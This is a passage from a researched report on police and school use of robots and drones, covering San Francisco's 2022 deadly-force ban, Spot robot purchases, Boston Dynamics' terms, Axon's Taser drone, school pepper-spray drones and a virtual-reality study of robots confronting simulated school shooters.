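Opponents also expected police to use armed robots more widely over time. EFF (2022) noted that San Francisco police could deploy robots for purposes that included "criminal apprehensions" and "executing a warrant", and argued that they could therefore take an armed robot to every arrest and every search. This reading is correct, because the strict conditions applied to killing with the robot and nothing stopped officers from bringing one already armed. If a routine search went wrong, the armed robot would be available, and officers would have a reason to call the danger imminent. As a precedent for wider use, EFF cited the Predator drone, a military aircraft that later flew over American protests.

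The third argument was about race. Between 2013 and 2021, black people were 9.7 times more likely than white people to be killed by San Francisco police, and Latino people 4.3 times more likely, according to the ACLU of Northern California. Walton, who is black, rejected the charge that he was anti-police and called his position "pro people of color". The figures suggest who would be harmed most if the other two predictions came true, but they describe killings by existing means, so they cannot show that robots would lead to more killings.

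### Why the board changed its mind

San Francisco ordinances need two votes, and the second is usually a formality. For the police robot ordinance, a week of national news coverage came between the two. 48 Hills' *Public outrage works* (2022) counted 44 community and civil-rights groups that demanded a change. On Monday 5 December, more than 100 people protested outside City Hall, joined by the three supervisors who had voted no in the first vote.

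Five supervisors switched their votes: Chan, Peskin, Gordon Mar, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safai. Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Even someone who trusted San Francisco's police could share this concern, because a department elsewhere could copy the permission without the three authorising officers or the annual review. Lindsay-Poland suspected that other departments would want the same authority if anyone asked them. Peskin wanted police to keep using robots to inspect dangerous places and remove bombs while the debate over deadly force continued. According to AFSC, some supervisors had been inclined towards a ban all along but needed public support to vote for one.

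Rafael Mandelman, Matt Dorsey and Catherine Stefani kept to their original votes. Supporters of the policy argued that nothing of substance had changed in a week. Neither the facts nor the text had changed, but the public had had very little time to read the text. Wynkoop reports in *Killer Police Robots Won't Be Coming to SF After All* that Ronen complained police had not given the required 30 days' notice. The police had posted a draft in May, but it did not mention force. The version that the committee recommended was 15 days old at the first vote, and the supervisors amended it again that evening.

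Reports of the second vote differ. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press story, reports that the board voted unanimously for the ban, while Engadget's *San Francisco reverses approval of killer robot policy* gives the result as 8 to 3. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) show that the board first passed the amendment inserting the ban by 8 to 3, then passed the whole equipment policy, including the ban, by 11 to 0, with the three supervisors who had opposed the amendment voting in favor.

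According to the minutes, Peskin first moved only to strike the conditions that the board had added on 29 November, and the motion passed 6 to 5. Read literally, it would have restored the looser police wording that preceded them, without banning robots from using deadly force. The supervisors unanimously rescinded that vote, and Peskin then proposed a new sentence: "robots will not be used as a deadly force option."

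### After the ban

On the same day, the board sent the Rules Committee a copy of the ordinance, cut down to the part on robots, so that the committee could reconsider whether to allow deadly force in limited cases. The main ordinance passed its final vote 10 to 1 on 13 December, with Dorsey against. Breed signed it on 22 December, and it took effect a month later.

Nothing suggests that the committee ever sent a new version back. When Preston asked about police plans to buy equipment in 2024, the San Francisco Police Department replied in its *Response to AB 481 Letter of Inquiry* (2024) that the new $269,800 purchase "will not be used as a deadly force option". In May 2026 the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still contained the sentence from December 2022. On 30 June 2026 the board voted 11 to 0 to approve the department's latest annual report and the continued use of the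 equipment, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026). The eleven included Dorsey, Mandelman and Melgar, who had all voted for deadly robots in November 2022.

The ban is narrower than the sentence Peskin first proposed, because it prohibits only deadly force rather than all force. The policy still allows robots in criminal apprehensions, and it lists barricaded suspects among the authorised occasions for using breaching tools, which include a robot-mounted disruptor. Whether a breaching charge counts as deadly force is less clear than it should be. In its statement after the November vote, the police department classed such a charge as an intermediate force option, or as a higher grade "in the case of serious injury or death", so the classification depends partly on the harm the charge causes. The Interior Department's definition is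 based on the risk beforehand, so a charge that could kill a person behind a wall would be deadly force whether or not anyone died. San Francisco could remove the doubt by adopting that definition for robots.

The sentence also appears only in the section on ground robots. Drones come under a separate policy that the board approved later, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Police are still not free to arm a drone, because AB 481 treats weaponised aircraft as a separate category and the department has none, according to its equipment policy. Enforcement is another weak point, because the ordinance disclaims any liability in damages for breaching it. A person whom police injured with a robot in violation of the ban would have to sue on other grounds, such as the Fourth Amendment.

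### San Diego's tracked vehicle, 2026

In July 2026, San Diego's city council unanimously approved a police robot that can use force, though not a gun or a bomb. An officer can drive the Tactical Custom Armored Track Loader, or TAC-CAT, from inside or by remote control. It can break through doors and walls and release gas, according to *San Diego Police to Add TAC-CAT Vehicle for High-Risk Incidents*. Police want it for standoffs, active shooters and rescuing trapped people. The donor is the San Diego Special Weapons and Tactics Association, according to Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (2026), and the cost is $365,000, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2026).

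The machine's supporters call the gas non-lethal, though "less-lethal" is more accurate. Breaking through walls may be more dangerous, because a collapsing wall can kill and the operator of an armoured loader cannot always know who is behind it. The risk is much the same with an officer in the cab, who may have no better view of what is behind the wall.

The TAC-CAT carries cameras, so San Diego also reviewed it under its surveillance ordinance. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2026) allows only SWAT officers trained as operators to use the machine, and a SWAT supervisor must authorise and supervise each deployment. San Francisco's short-lived policy had allowed only three of the department's most senior officers to authorise using a robot to kill someone. San Diego's rule applies to every deployment, whether the operator uses the machine to look through a window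 or knock down a wall.

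## Unarmed robots in New York, Los Angeles, Massachusetts and at ICE

Most police robots carry no weapon and cannot knock down walls, but they still affect how much force officers use, and people object to them. The best known is the four-legged Spot. Boston Dynamics put it on general sale in 2020 for just under $75,000, and buyers had to agree not to arm it or use it to harm or intimidate anyone, according to *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale*, an Associated Press story that CBS News carried. By late 2025 about 2,000 were in use worldwide, mostly in industry, Kelly reports.

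### Massachusetts: a robot under fire

The Massachusetts State Police bomb squad leased a Spot robot in 2019 as a "mobile remote observation device", according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). Spot was not yet on general sale. The State Police bought one in 2020 and another in 2022, mostly with state grants. Each cost about $250,000 with add-ons, more than three times the 2020 list price. In 2024, one helped assess a chemical accident at a middle school in North Andover.

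The same year, in Hyannis on Cape Cod, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The bomb squad sent Spot into the house. The man knocked it over, and when it got back up, he shot it three times. Police then used tear gas and arrested him. "It did its job," trooper John Ragosa, who operated the robot, told Kelly. "The suspect was stunned, thinking 'What is this dog?'"

If an officer had gone in first, the man might have shot at the officer, who could lawfully have shot back. The law allows deadly force to protect people, not equipment, so shooting a $250,000 robot does not by itself justify killing the shooter. It does show that he is armed and willing to fire, and a court would consider that along with his earlier shots at officers. A department could settle the question in advance by stating in its policy that damage to a robot is never grounds for deadly force.

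Kelly writes that police sent Spot to corner the man, which goes beyond watching him. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that police seize a driver when they deliberately stop him with a roadblock. By the same reasoning, police who use a robot to block someone's way down a hallway may have seized that person, and the seizure has to be reasonable even if the robot never touches anyone. Police in St. Petersburg, Florida, used Spot more cautiously in 2022, after a man crashed his car while trying to kidnap his son. They sent the robot up to him to watch him and see whether he was armed.

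### Taking the weapon away

Police have also used robots to disarm people. In September 2016, two months after the Dallas killing, Los Angeles County deputies surrounded a man wanted for attempted murder who had barricaded himself in the desert near Lancaster with a rifle. While deputies in front of him held his attention, an operator drove a bomb-disposal robot up behind him and used its arm to take the rifle, and the man surrendered. Isaacs and colleagues list this case beside Dallas in their discussion of force by robots, although the robot hurt nobody. The case does not show that Dallas police could have done the same, because Micah Johnson was holding his rifle and watching the hallway, while the man in Lancaster had let go of his and was looking the other way.

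Sacramento County deputies disarmed a man with a drone in June 2026. They had tracked a wanted parolee with a history of violence to a house, where he stopped answering negotiators. NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) reports that Deputy Tom Lee then flew a drone inside and found the man in a dark corner of the garage, unresponsive but gripping a large knife. He might have been waiting for someone to come close. The team taped a vehicle-recovery magnet to the drone, and Lee flew it to within inches of the man, where the magnet snapped onto the knife and pulled it out of his hand. Deputies then realised that he was only partly conscious, not lying in ambush.

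The deputies sent in a robot dog called Buster to clear away debris, then a live police dog, which bit the man. The bite was minor, and the deputies may have worried about a second weapon. But the knife was gone and they knew he was not alert, so he posed little of the immediate threat that courts must consider under *Graham*. The deputies used force even though the drone had removed a reason for it. Rules that covered only the drone would not have applied to the decision to send in the live dog.

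The magnet also shows a drawback of a strict list of permitted attachments. A list for drones like the one in Oakland's order would probably have ruled out the magnet, since nobody had thought of it before that day. It might be better to ban anything designed to injure and let a supervisor approve other attachments on the spot.

### New York: a lease cancelled, then two robots bought

New York police began testing a Spot in 2020 under a $94,000 lease and called it Digidog. Officers sent it into a Bronx home after a report of armed intruders, and used it to carry food to hostages in Queens. After the Bronx deployment in February 2021, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez objected that the city was testing surveillance machines on poor communities of colour whose schools were short of money. In April a video of the robot at a public housing block in Manhattan spread online, and the department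 cancelled the lease that month. A spokesman for Mayor Bill de Blasio called the robot creepy and alienating. John Miller, a deputy police commissioner, complained that critics had made it a target in arguments about race and surveillance.

Kelly reports that critics questioned the robot's wider role in surveillance and its cost at a time of tight city budgets. Nobody had claimed that the robot had hurt anyone.

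In April 2023 a new mayor, former police captain Eric Adams, brought Digidog back. The city bought two for $750,000, about eight times the value of the lease it had cancelled. Adams said the city had backed down before because of a few loud people, and that he did not operate that way.

The protest in New York got the robot lease cancelled but produced no rule, so the next mayor could undo the result by buying the robots. City councilman Ben Kallos proposed a ban on armed police robots in 2021, but the council did not pass it, and it would not have applied to an unarmed Spot. Opponents in San Francisco, by contrast, had won a written ban that lasted.

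### Why people object to a robot with no weapon

Some people object to Spot's cameras because police can take them into homes, where fixed cameras do not reach. Others object to who has to deal with the robots first. Honolulu police used one to interact with homeless residents, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026). Some also expect police to eventually arm robots they now call harmless, and the votes in Oakland and San Francisco did not ease that concern.

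The robot's shape matters too. In the American South, slave patrols used dogs to hunt people who had escaped. In May 1963, police in Birmingham, Alabama, set dogs on black civil rights demonstrators, and photographs of the attacks were published around the world. The Department of Justice's 2015 report on the police in Ferguson, Missouri, found that in every dog bite where the person's race was known, that person was black. Police dogs are a means of force, so to people who know this history, a dog-shaped police robot in a public housing block looks like one too, rather than like a mobile camera.

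This history explains the anger at Digidog, but it is weak evidence that the robot is dangerous, since it cannot bite. The tracked robots that bomb squads use also carry cameras and have drawn far less anger, which suggests that Digidog's shape accounts for some of the reaction. The comparison is imperfect, though, because bomb squads mostly use tracked robots on suspicious packages, while Digidog was walking through people's homes.

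Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) worries about the opposite effect. She told Kelly that calling the machine a dog is an "affectionate framing" that gets the public used to another piece of police technology. Both effects seem possible, in different people. Ryan Calo, the robotics scholar who defended the Dallas decision, says in the same article that the unease "is not just a psychological quirk". He expects heavy use of robots to make police seem less human and damage their ties with the community. His objection would hold even if no robot ever hurt anybody, because it concerns the conversations officers would no longer have. He still supports using robots in situations that a department has specified in writing beforehand.

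### Los Angeles and Seattle: approval with conditions

Los Angeles set conditions on its police department's use of a donated robot. The Los Angeles Police Foundation, a private charity, offered to give the department a Spot worth about $278,000. Under AB 481, the city council had to vote on the gift. The council put off its decision in March 2023, when many residents spoke against the robot, and accepted it on 23 May by 8 votes to 4. Police may use the robot in incidents that call for a SWAT team, such as standoffs with barricaded suspects, but not on routine patrol. They may not arm it or fit it with facial recognition, and they must report to the council every three months on how they use it.

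The donation avoided one of the complaints heard in New York, because the city did not have to give up other spending to get the robot. A donation can also make a robot easier to approve than it should be. Even when a donor pays for the machine, as one did for San Diego's armoured loader, the city is still responsible for what officers do with it.

Seattle's police bomb squad announced its own Spot in November 2026. The robot cost $360,000, paid from a federal grant that the city council approved in April after an assessment of privacy and security risks. The squad already had five tracked robots, but TechSpot reports that Spot is lighter and can climb stairs, and that its operator can open a door and put a suspected bomb in a container from nearly a mile away. The department plans to buy a second one. It has not disclosed how often it has used the first, which is the kind of information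 that Los Angeles's reports are supposed to include.

Seattle police said that Spot cannot carry weapons. Policy and contract forbid it, but the robot could probably carry one, because it takes payloads and has an arm that can pick up a bomb. Isaacs and colleagues note that Ghost Robotics, a rival manufacturer, has already demonstrated a robot equipped with a firearm.

### ICE: a $1.3 million order

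On 27 August 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, published a plan to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot robots. The Next Web reported that the entry was a forecast, not a contract, and that ICE did not intend to invite competing bids. It also reported that the entry gave the place of performance as Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, without explaining why. The notice described a remotely operated robot for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment", as quoted in *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (Barr, 2026). The next day ICE posted a separate market-research notice about four-legged robots, with draft specifications and no promise to buy, according to *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (Caldwell, 2026).

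ICE then signed a $1,304,296 order on 25 September with RADeCO, a Connecticut distributor for Boston Dynamics. Wriston and Chapin (2026) found the order in a federal contract record and reported it in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*. RADeCO made the only offer, and the purchase never appeared on the government's website for contract opportunities. ICE bought the Cerberus, a version of Spot with thermal cameras, long-range communications and software for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The Next Web had guessed from the list price that the budget might buy a few dozen robots at most. At the price Massachusetts paid, $1.3 million would buy about five robots, and at Seattle's price, three or four.

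ICE wants the robots to search places that could be dangerous to people, such as tunnels at the south-west border, according to Terpstra's *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (2026). The sensors suit that purpose, but the buyer is a less obvious fit. The order is for ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs, and Wriston and Chapin could not establish why a tactical office needed the full detection package. In October another part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, brought first responders to El Paso to try out the Cerberus. The programme's manager spoke of bomb technicians and tactical teams working deep inside buildings, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026).

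ICE's explanation covers more than tunnels. According to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*, a spokesperson said the robot could help officers to "resolve incidents without immediately introducing personnel into a dangerous area", which would cover a standoff or a house search. Berkemeyer reports in *ICE to Spend $2 Million on Strange New Kind of K-9 Unit* that a senior DHS official told NBC News the robots will not make arrests. That is only partly reassuring, because a robot can still open a door and find a person for agents to arrest.

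Opponents object mostly to ICE itself. "The last thing ICE needs is a camera-equipped canine that can open doors," said Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, in FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*. ICE officers had shot and killed several people, and in the same week as the robot notice the agency awarded a $16.7 million contract for 6,000 pairs of gloves that deliver electric shocks. The notice describes only inspection work, and none of this means that ICE intends to arm Spot. But Kelly reports that ICE had earlier spent about $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian company Icor that can release smoke bombs.

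No city council had a say in ICE's purchase, and AB 481 does not bind federal agencies. ICE officers must still follow the Constitution and federal policy on force, but the clearest published rules about these robots come from their manufacturer.

### What Boston Dynamics forbids

When news of ICE's plan broke, Boston Dynamics said that "any attempted weaponization" of its robots "is strictly prohibited". It cited its terms and conditions, its ethical principles and an open letter.

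Boston Dynamics organised the letter in October 2022, weeks before San Francisco's first vote, and five other robotics companies signed it. Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* explains that a small number of people had been making "makeshift efforts" to arm robots that anyone could buy. The six companies pledged not to weaponise their robots or the software that runs them, and not to support customers who did. They also promised to review customers' planned uses "when possible". The letter did not object to technologies that governments already used for defence and law enforcement, so it did not oppose all police use of force by robot. It also asked policymakers to act, and Boston Dynamics has since supported state legislation against arming robots.

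Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) are more exact than the letter. They prohibit intentionally using the robot "to harm or intimidate any person or animal", as a weapon, or to enable a weapon. This prohibition is wider than San Francisco's ban, which covers only deadly force. The terms would rule out pepper spray and stun guns as well as explosives.

American police who buy Spot must also adopt a policy on its use and publish it before the first robot arrives. The policy should address privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponisation, and operators must take Boston Dynamics' basic training course. Public safety customers also agree to prepare a communications strategy and review it with the company, possibly because of its experience in New York. The terms don't specify what the policy must provide on any of these subjects except weapons, which the contract bans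 anyway, so a department could meet the requirement with a page of generalities. Still, a published policy gives residents and reporters a standard to hold the police to, and in a state without a law like AB 481 it may be the only such document.

The word "intimidate" is harder to apply, and the terms do not define it. In Hyannis, police sent Spot to corner an armed man, and the robot's operator was pleased that the man was stunned. That could arguably be called intimidation. Yet Boston Dynamics told Kelly how many SWAT teams use Spot, for an article that described the standoff, so the company presumably reads the word more narrowly, perhaps as covering only threats that serve no safety purpose.

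### What a contract can enforce

The Boston radio station WBUR, whose story NHPR carried, asked Boston Dynamics what happens if a customer breaks these rules, but it did not respond. In its published principles, the company promises only "appropriate measures".

Under Boston Dynamics' sale terms, a buyer who arms the robot or uses it to harm someone loses the warranty. The software licence also ends automatically, and the company "may disable some or all Product functionality". The usual cap on damages does not apply to such a breach, and the buyer must generally cover the company's costs if an injured person sues the company. These are real penalties, because a department that lost the software would be left with an expensive robot it could not use. But the company decides whether to disable a robot, and it has not said whether it would do so to a police customer.

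A manufacturer has more control over a robot it leases than one it sells. A buyer owns the robot on delivery, but under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), a leased robot remains the company's property. The company can inspect it on ten days' written notice, cancel the lease after a serious breach and take the robot back. New York's police leased their first Spot and bought the next two, moving to the arrangement that gives the manufacturer less control.

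None of these remedies is likely to help while an officer is misusing the robot. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave FedScoop the example of ICE agents using robot dogs to trap fleeing migrants. He said the practical checks at that point are the agent at the controls and the government's network configuration, "not a vendor override". Boston Dynamics would first have to learn what was happening, and then reach a robot that might not be connected to anything outside the agency. Switching a robot off during a standoff could also put somebody in danger. Eddington concludes that the company's promise is worth almost nothing at the moment of abuse. That seems right, though an agency that expects to lose its robots afterwards has some reason not to misuse them.

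The terms are meant to protect people who are not parties to them. Someone injured by an armed Spot could sue the police under the Fourth Amendment, but could not ordinarily sue them for breaking a promise to Boston Dynamics. ICE bought its robots from a distributor, RADeCO, so whether it made the same promises depends on RADeCO's contract. If the standard terms apply, ICE had to publish a policy on Spot before the first delivery.

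A manufacturer can also change its mind. Adam Bry is chief executive of Skydio, which supplies fleets of drones to American police. On a podcast in 2026, he was asked about the belief that Skydio would stop the military from arming its drones. "This is an area where I've gotten some things wrong," he replied, in remarks quoted by EFF. He said it was easy to sit in a Silicon Valley office and ban uses that seemed bad, and that doing so was "ultimately misguided".

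EFF takes this to mean that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do with its drones. That goes further than what Bry said, because he was asked about the military and did not say that police could arm the drones. But his reason would apply just as well to a police department. Boston Dynamics could likewise rewrite its terms for future sales without giving customers or the public a say. Speaking to Kelly, Lipton compared the problem to firearms, where the rules on how people may use a gun do not depend on who made it.

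## Drones meant to stop school shooters

Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, announced on 2 June 2022 that it was developing a drone that could fire a Taser at a school shooter. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, while police waited more than an hour to enter the classroom. Axon paused the project four days after announcing it. In 2026 a start-up equipped a Florida high school with drones that spray pepper gel.

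### Axon's Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told its AI Ethics Board, a panel of outside advisers, that it was planning a Taser that would attach to drones and robots. Axon's hand-held Taser 7 had a range of 25 feet at most, so police facing an armed person often relied on guns instead. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the use it found most persuasive, flying a Taser to an armed person whom police might otherwise have shot. The board designed a trial with strict conditions. A supervisor would have to approve each shot before the weapon unlocked. The operator would have to be at the scene and, where safe, able to see both the drone and the suspect. The public could see video of every use. The board then voted 8 to 4 against the trial, despite these conditions.

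The board worried, among other things, that police would use force more often. It had asked for a review of research on ordinary Tasers, which Axon agreed to fund. The results were mixed. In Chicago, officers who received Tasers used force 10 percent more often overall and did not use their guns any less. A British study found 23 percent more force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, though the more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of heavier force, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger. The Chicago figures give some support to the ACLU's warning after Dallas about the overuse of stun guns.

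Less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced the school drone, a use that the board had never considered. In a concept video that Barrett (2022) described, the drones were kept in school ceilings, in housings like smoke detectors, ready for a trained pilot to launch remotely. Software would help aim the Taser, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022), but a human operator would make every decision to use force and accept legal and moral responsibility for it. Axon expected a working prototype in 2023 and a finished system in 2024.

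Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, had imagined a similar system in a 2019 book, which The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) summarises. Microphones detect gunfire in a daycare centre, a drone drops from its housing within a second, software scans for muzzle flashes, and police fire the Taser remotely, all in two seconds. A person still pulls the trigger, but has almost no time to check the software's results.

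Barry Friedman, who chaired the board and later co-wrote *Regulating Police Robots*, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board. On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said the drone had "no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem" and objected to the live camera surveillance that would activate it. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one who had supported it must have resigned too. Ryan Calo, who had defended the Dallas killing, was among the nine.

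Smith then paused the programme, saying in a statement carried by Police Magazine that the delivery date had only been "an expression of what could be possible". Axon did not give up the idea. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker whose "sound distraction system" fires a salvo of five bangs, each louder than a handgun, as Isaacs and colleagues noted. That September a spokesperson told The Markup that Axon was still exploring the Taser drone but had no product for sale. This seems to be the company's last detailed statement about it. In July 2026 EFF still described the project as paused, and there is no sign that Axon has sold one.

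### Campus Guardian Angel

Campus Guardian Angel, which some reports call Mithril Defense, is a start-up in Austin, Texas. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, launched it in December 2023. He told Blad (*Drones to Stop School Shootings*, 2026) that the idea came from Ukrainian forces' use of drones against Russia.

The drones sit in armoured boxes in school hallways. When a teacher presses a panic button or uses an app, the alarm goes to a control room in Austin, where staff can use the school's cameras to check whether the threat is real. A pilot then flies a drone to the attacker using the drone's video feed. Blad reports that the company's five pilots came from competitive drone racing and work with former emergency dispatchers and SWAT officers. The drones are teleoperated, but the operator is about a thousand miles away in Florida's case, while the Axon board had wanted the operator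 at the scene.

According to The Washington Times (2025), the pilot then orders the attacker through a loudspeaker to drop the gun. If that fails, the pilot uses sirens, then pepper rounds, then flash-bang grenades, and finally rams the attacker with the drone. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that the system in use by October 2026 had sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel.

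The company calls all of this non-lethal, but that is doubtful for the ramming. The Washington Times gives the drones' weight as four to six pounds, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) puts the ramming speed at 60 miles an hour. At that speed, a drone carries roughly six to eight times the energy of a baseball pitched at 90 miles an hour. The drone would spread the impact over a larger area than a ball does, but a blow to a teenager's head or neck could still cause serious injury.

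It is less clear who decides to use force than who flies the drone. The Washington Times reports that only a sworn school district officer may authorise force. But the company aims to confront the attacker within 15 seconds of the call, and published accounts do not explain how an officer would learn what was happening and approve force in that time. Georgia also plans to try the drones in schools that have no officer on campus. If the officer gives permission in advance, the pilot in Austin decides whether a particular person is the attacker.

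In April 2025, Marston said in *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools* (Magill, 2025) that the company was still working out when its staff could use force and who would take responsibility. He also said that staff could "act by ourselves" while police were on their way. The rule about sworn officers may be the company's later answer to these questions. The rule matters legally because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and people acting for it. If a private pilot sprays a student on a police officer's authority, a court might well treat the pilot as acting for the government, but no court appears to have decided such a case.

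Once police arrive, the drones are supposed to fly ahead of them, search rooms and send back video. In January 2026 local, state and federal officers practised this at an empty high school in Boerne, Texas, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos*. The drones looked for a pretend gunman and carried medical supplies to actors playing the wounded. In Georgia, local and school police are due to train with the drones too, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*.

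### The Florida and Georgia pilots

Florida approved $557,000 in June 2025 for a drone trial in three school districts. *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025) lists them as Broward, Leon and Volusia. Deltona High School in Volusia County, which has about 1,700 students, got the system first, at the end of the 2025–26 school year. It planned for 39 drones. The other two schools are Boyd H. Anderson High School, near Fort Lauderdale, and Godby High School in Tallahassee. *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026) reported that students returned to schools with drones in August 2026.

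Georgia put $550,000 in its 2026 budget for a drone trial at five high schools, according to The Current (2026). One, Forsyth Central, declined to take part. In late May the other four (Coffee County, Gainesville, River Ridge and Statesboro) were still deciding, and in late July The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the state had not finalized the list of schools. The trial is due to run until June 2027. A charter school in Colorado is paying for its own drones. In August the company said it was protecting schools in three states, presumably these three, according to WBAP's *Austin Company Deploys School Safety Drones In Three States* (2026).

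Estimates of the cost vary. Marguerite Roza, an education finance professor at Georgetown University, told The Washington Times that the system seemed to cost about $20 per student per year, compared with $220 for a full-time security officer. The company told The Texas Tribune that the system costs $8 per student per month, or $96 a year. If Florida divided its grant equally, Deltona's share would be about $109 per student, which is much closer to the company's figure. At $109, the system would cost about half as much as an officer, but Marston says schools with drones will need officers as well.

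Neither state appears to have published results. Florida plans to count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times, and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. These measures are unlikely to show whether the drones stop shootings, because shootings are so rare. By 21 May, Education Week had counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths nationwide in 2026. The United States has about 100,000 public schools, so the chance that any of the few schools in these trials has a shooting this year is well below 1%. The trials could still produce useful figures on false alarms and on how long a drone takes to arrive when nobody has warned the pilots of a drill. Florida approved another $564,000 over the summer, before the drones had responded to anything.

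### The federal rule on armed drones

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids anyone to operate a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without permission from the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A dangerous weapon is anything used for, or "readily capable of", causing death or serious bodily injury, a definition taken from the law on weapons in federal buildings. Each violation carries a fine of up to $25,000. The section makes no exception for police, and some states have their own bans.

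Marston argues that pepper spray falls outside this definition. He is probably right about ordinary use, because the spray causes intense but temporary pain, and few people would call it readily capable of killing. His argument is weaker if the spray is used on someone with severe asthma in a closed room. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) does not settle the question, because it warns against attaching guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers to drones but does not mention irritant sprays. The inclusion of fireworks counts against the flash-bangs in the company's original plan, since a flash-bang is also an explosive. Ramming is harder to classify, because the drone itself can be dangerous but is hard to describe as something the drone is "equipped" with.

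The company has a second argument, which would make the definition irrelevant. Magill reports that the FAA regulates the national airspace, which does not include the inside of a school. That is the usual view of the agency's powers, but the wording of section 363 leaves some doubt. It bans operating an armed drone without saying where, whereas a privacy section of the same Act expressly applies to drones "in the national airspace system". Another section exempts drones in underground mines from FAA regulation. Congress would hardly have needed that exemption if the agency had no power over enclosed spaces, though it may just have wanted to reassure mining companies. No exemption mentions schools. A drone that followed an attacker into the car park would be in the national airspace on any reading.

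### A virtual-reality experiment

Researchers cannot test a robot on a real school shooter, so McClurg (2025), working with Alan Wagner at Pennsylvania State University, used virtual reality. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, university students and staff played the attacker in a virtual copy of Columbine High School in Colorado, the site of a 1999 massacre. All the participants were men, because nearly all school shooters are, and their average age was 23.5. Of the 172 participants, 150 finished. Thirteen stopped because they felt physically unwell, seven stopped because they were distressed, and two had equipment failures.

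Each participant wore a headset, walked by moving his feet and held a virtual handgun. After a tour of the school, he had five minutes to shoot as many people as he could. The virtual students and teachers hid or ran. Two wheeled robots, one on each floor, tried to get in his way, moving 30 percent faster than he walked. Unlike Campus Guardian Angel's drones, they steered themselves. The experiment assumed that the school's cameras could always locate the attacker.

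McClurg varied how the robot approached and how it tried to distract the participant. A passive robot followed five metres behind the participant, while an aggressive one raced to where its software predicted he would be five seconds later. Some robots had no added distraction, some had a siren and flashing lights, and some added a puff of smoke every second. McClurg planned to test every combination, but participants in early trials rarely noticed a passive robot without smoke, so the two versions of that kind were dropped. That left four groups with robots and one without, of about 30 people each.

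| Robot's approach | Distraction | Average number of victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | None | 35.2 | |
| Aggressive | Robot's presence only | 32.1 | −9% |
| Aggressive | Siren and lights | 29.2 | −17% |
| Passive | Siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
| Aggressive | Siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

The aggressive robot with smoke nearly halved the number of victims, a statistically significant difference. Most of the effect came from the smoke. Adding smoke to an aggressive robot that already had a siren and lights cut victims by 36 percent, whereas adding the siren and lights to a bare robot made no statistically significant difference. The aggressive approach also did not differ significantly from the passive one, although participants looked at the aggressive robot almost three times as much. For all the robots together, victims fell by 26 percent,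 but this result narrowly missed significance after the standard correction for the many hypotheses McClurg tested (p = 0.057, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

These results are less encouraging for the Florida drones than they look from the headline figure. Reports on those drones mention sirens and strobe lights, which did little in the experiment, but not smoke. The experiment did not simulate pepper gel or a 60-mile-an-hour collision, either of which might well do more than smoke, and it did not measure whether smoke slows down the people trying to escape.

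The comparison between having a robot and having none may also have a weakness. According to one passage in the paper, the group without a robot came from an earlier study. If so, McClurg did not randomly assign people to have a robot or not, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

Men playing a role may not react to a robot as a real school shooter would. To support using them, the paper cites earlier work by the same team, which found role-players statistically equivalent to real school shooters in the number of shots, accuracy and number of victims. Participants also said they took the task seriously, rating it 4.35 out of 5 on average. But no real attacker has ever faced a robot, so the earlier comparison covered only attacks without robots and cannot show that a real attacker would react to one in the same way.

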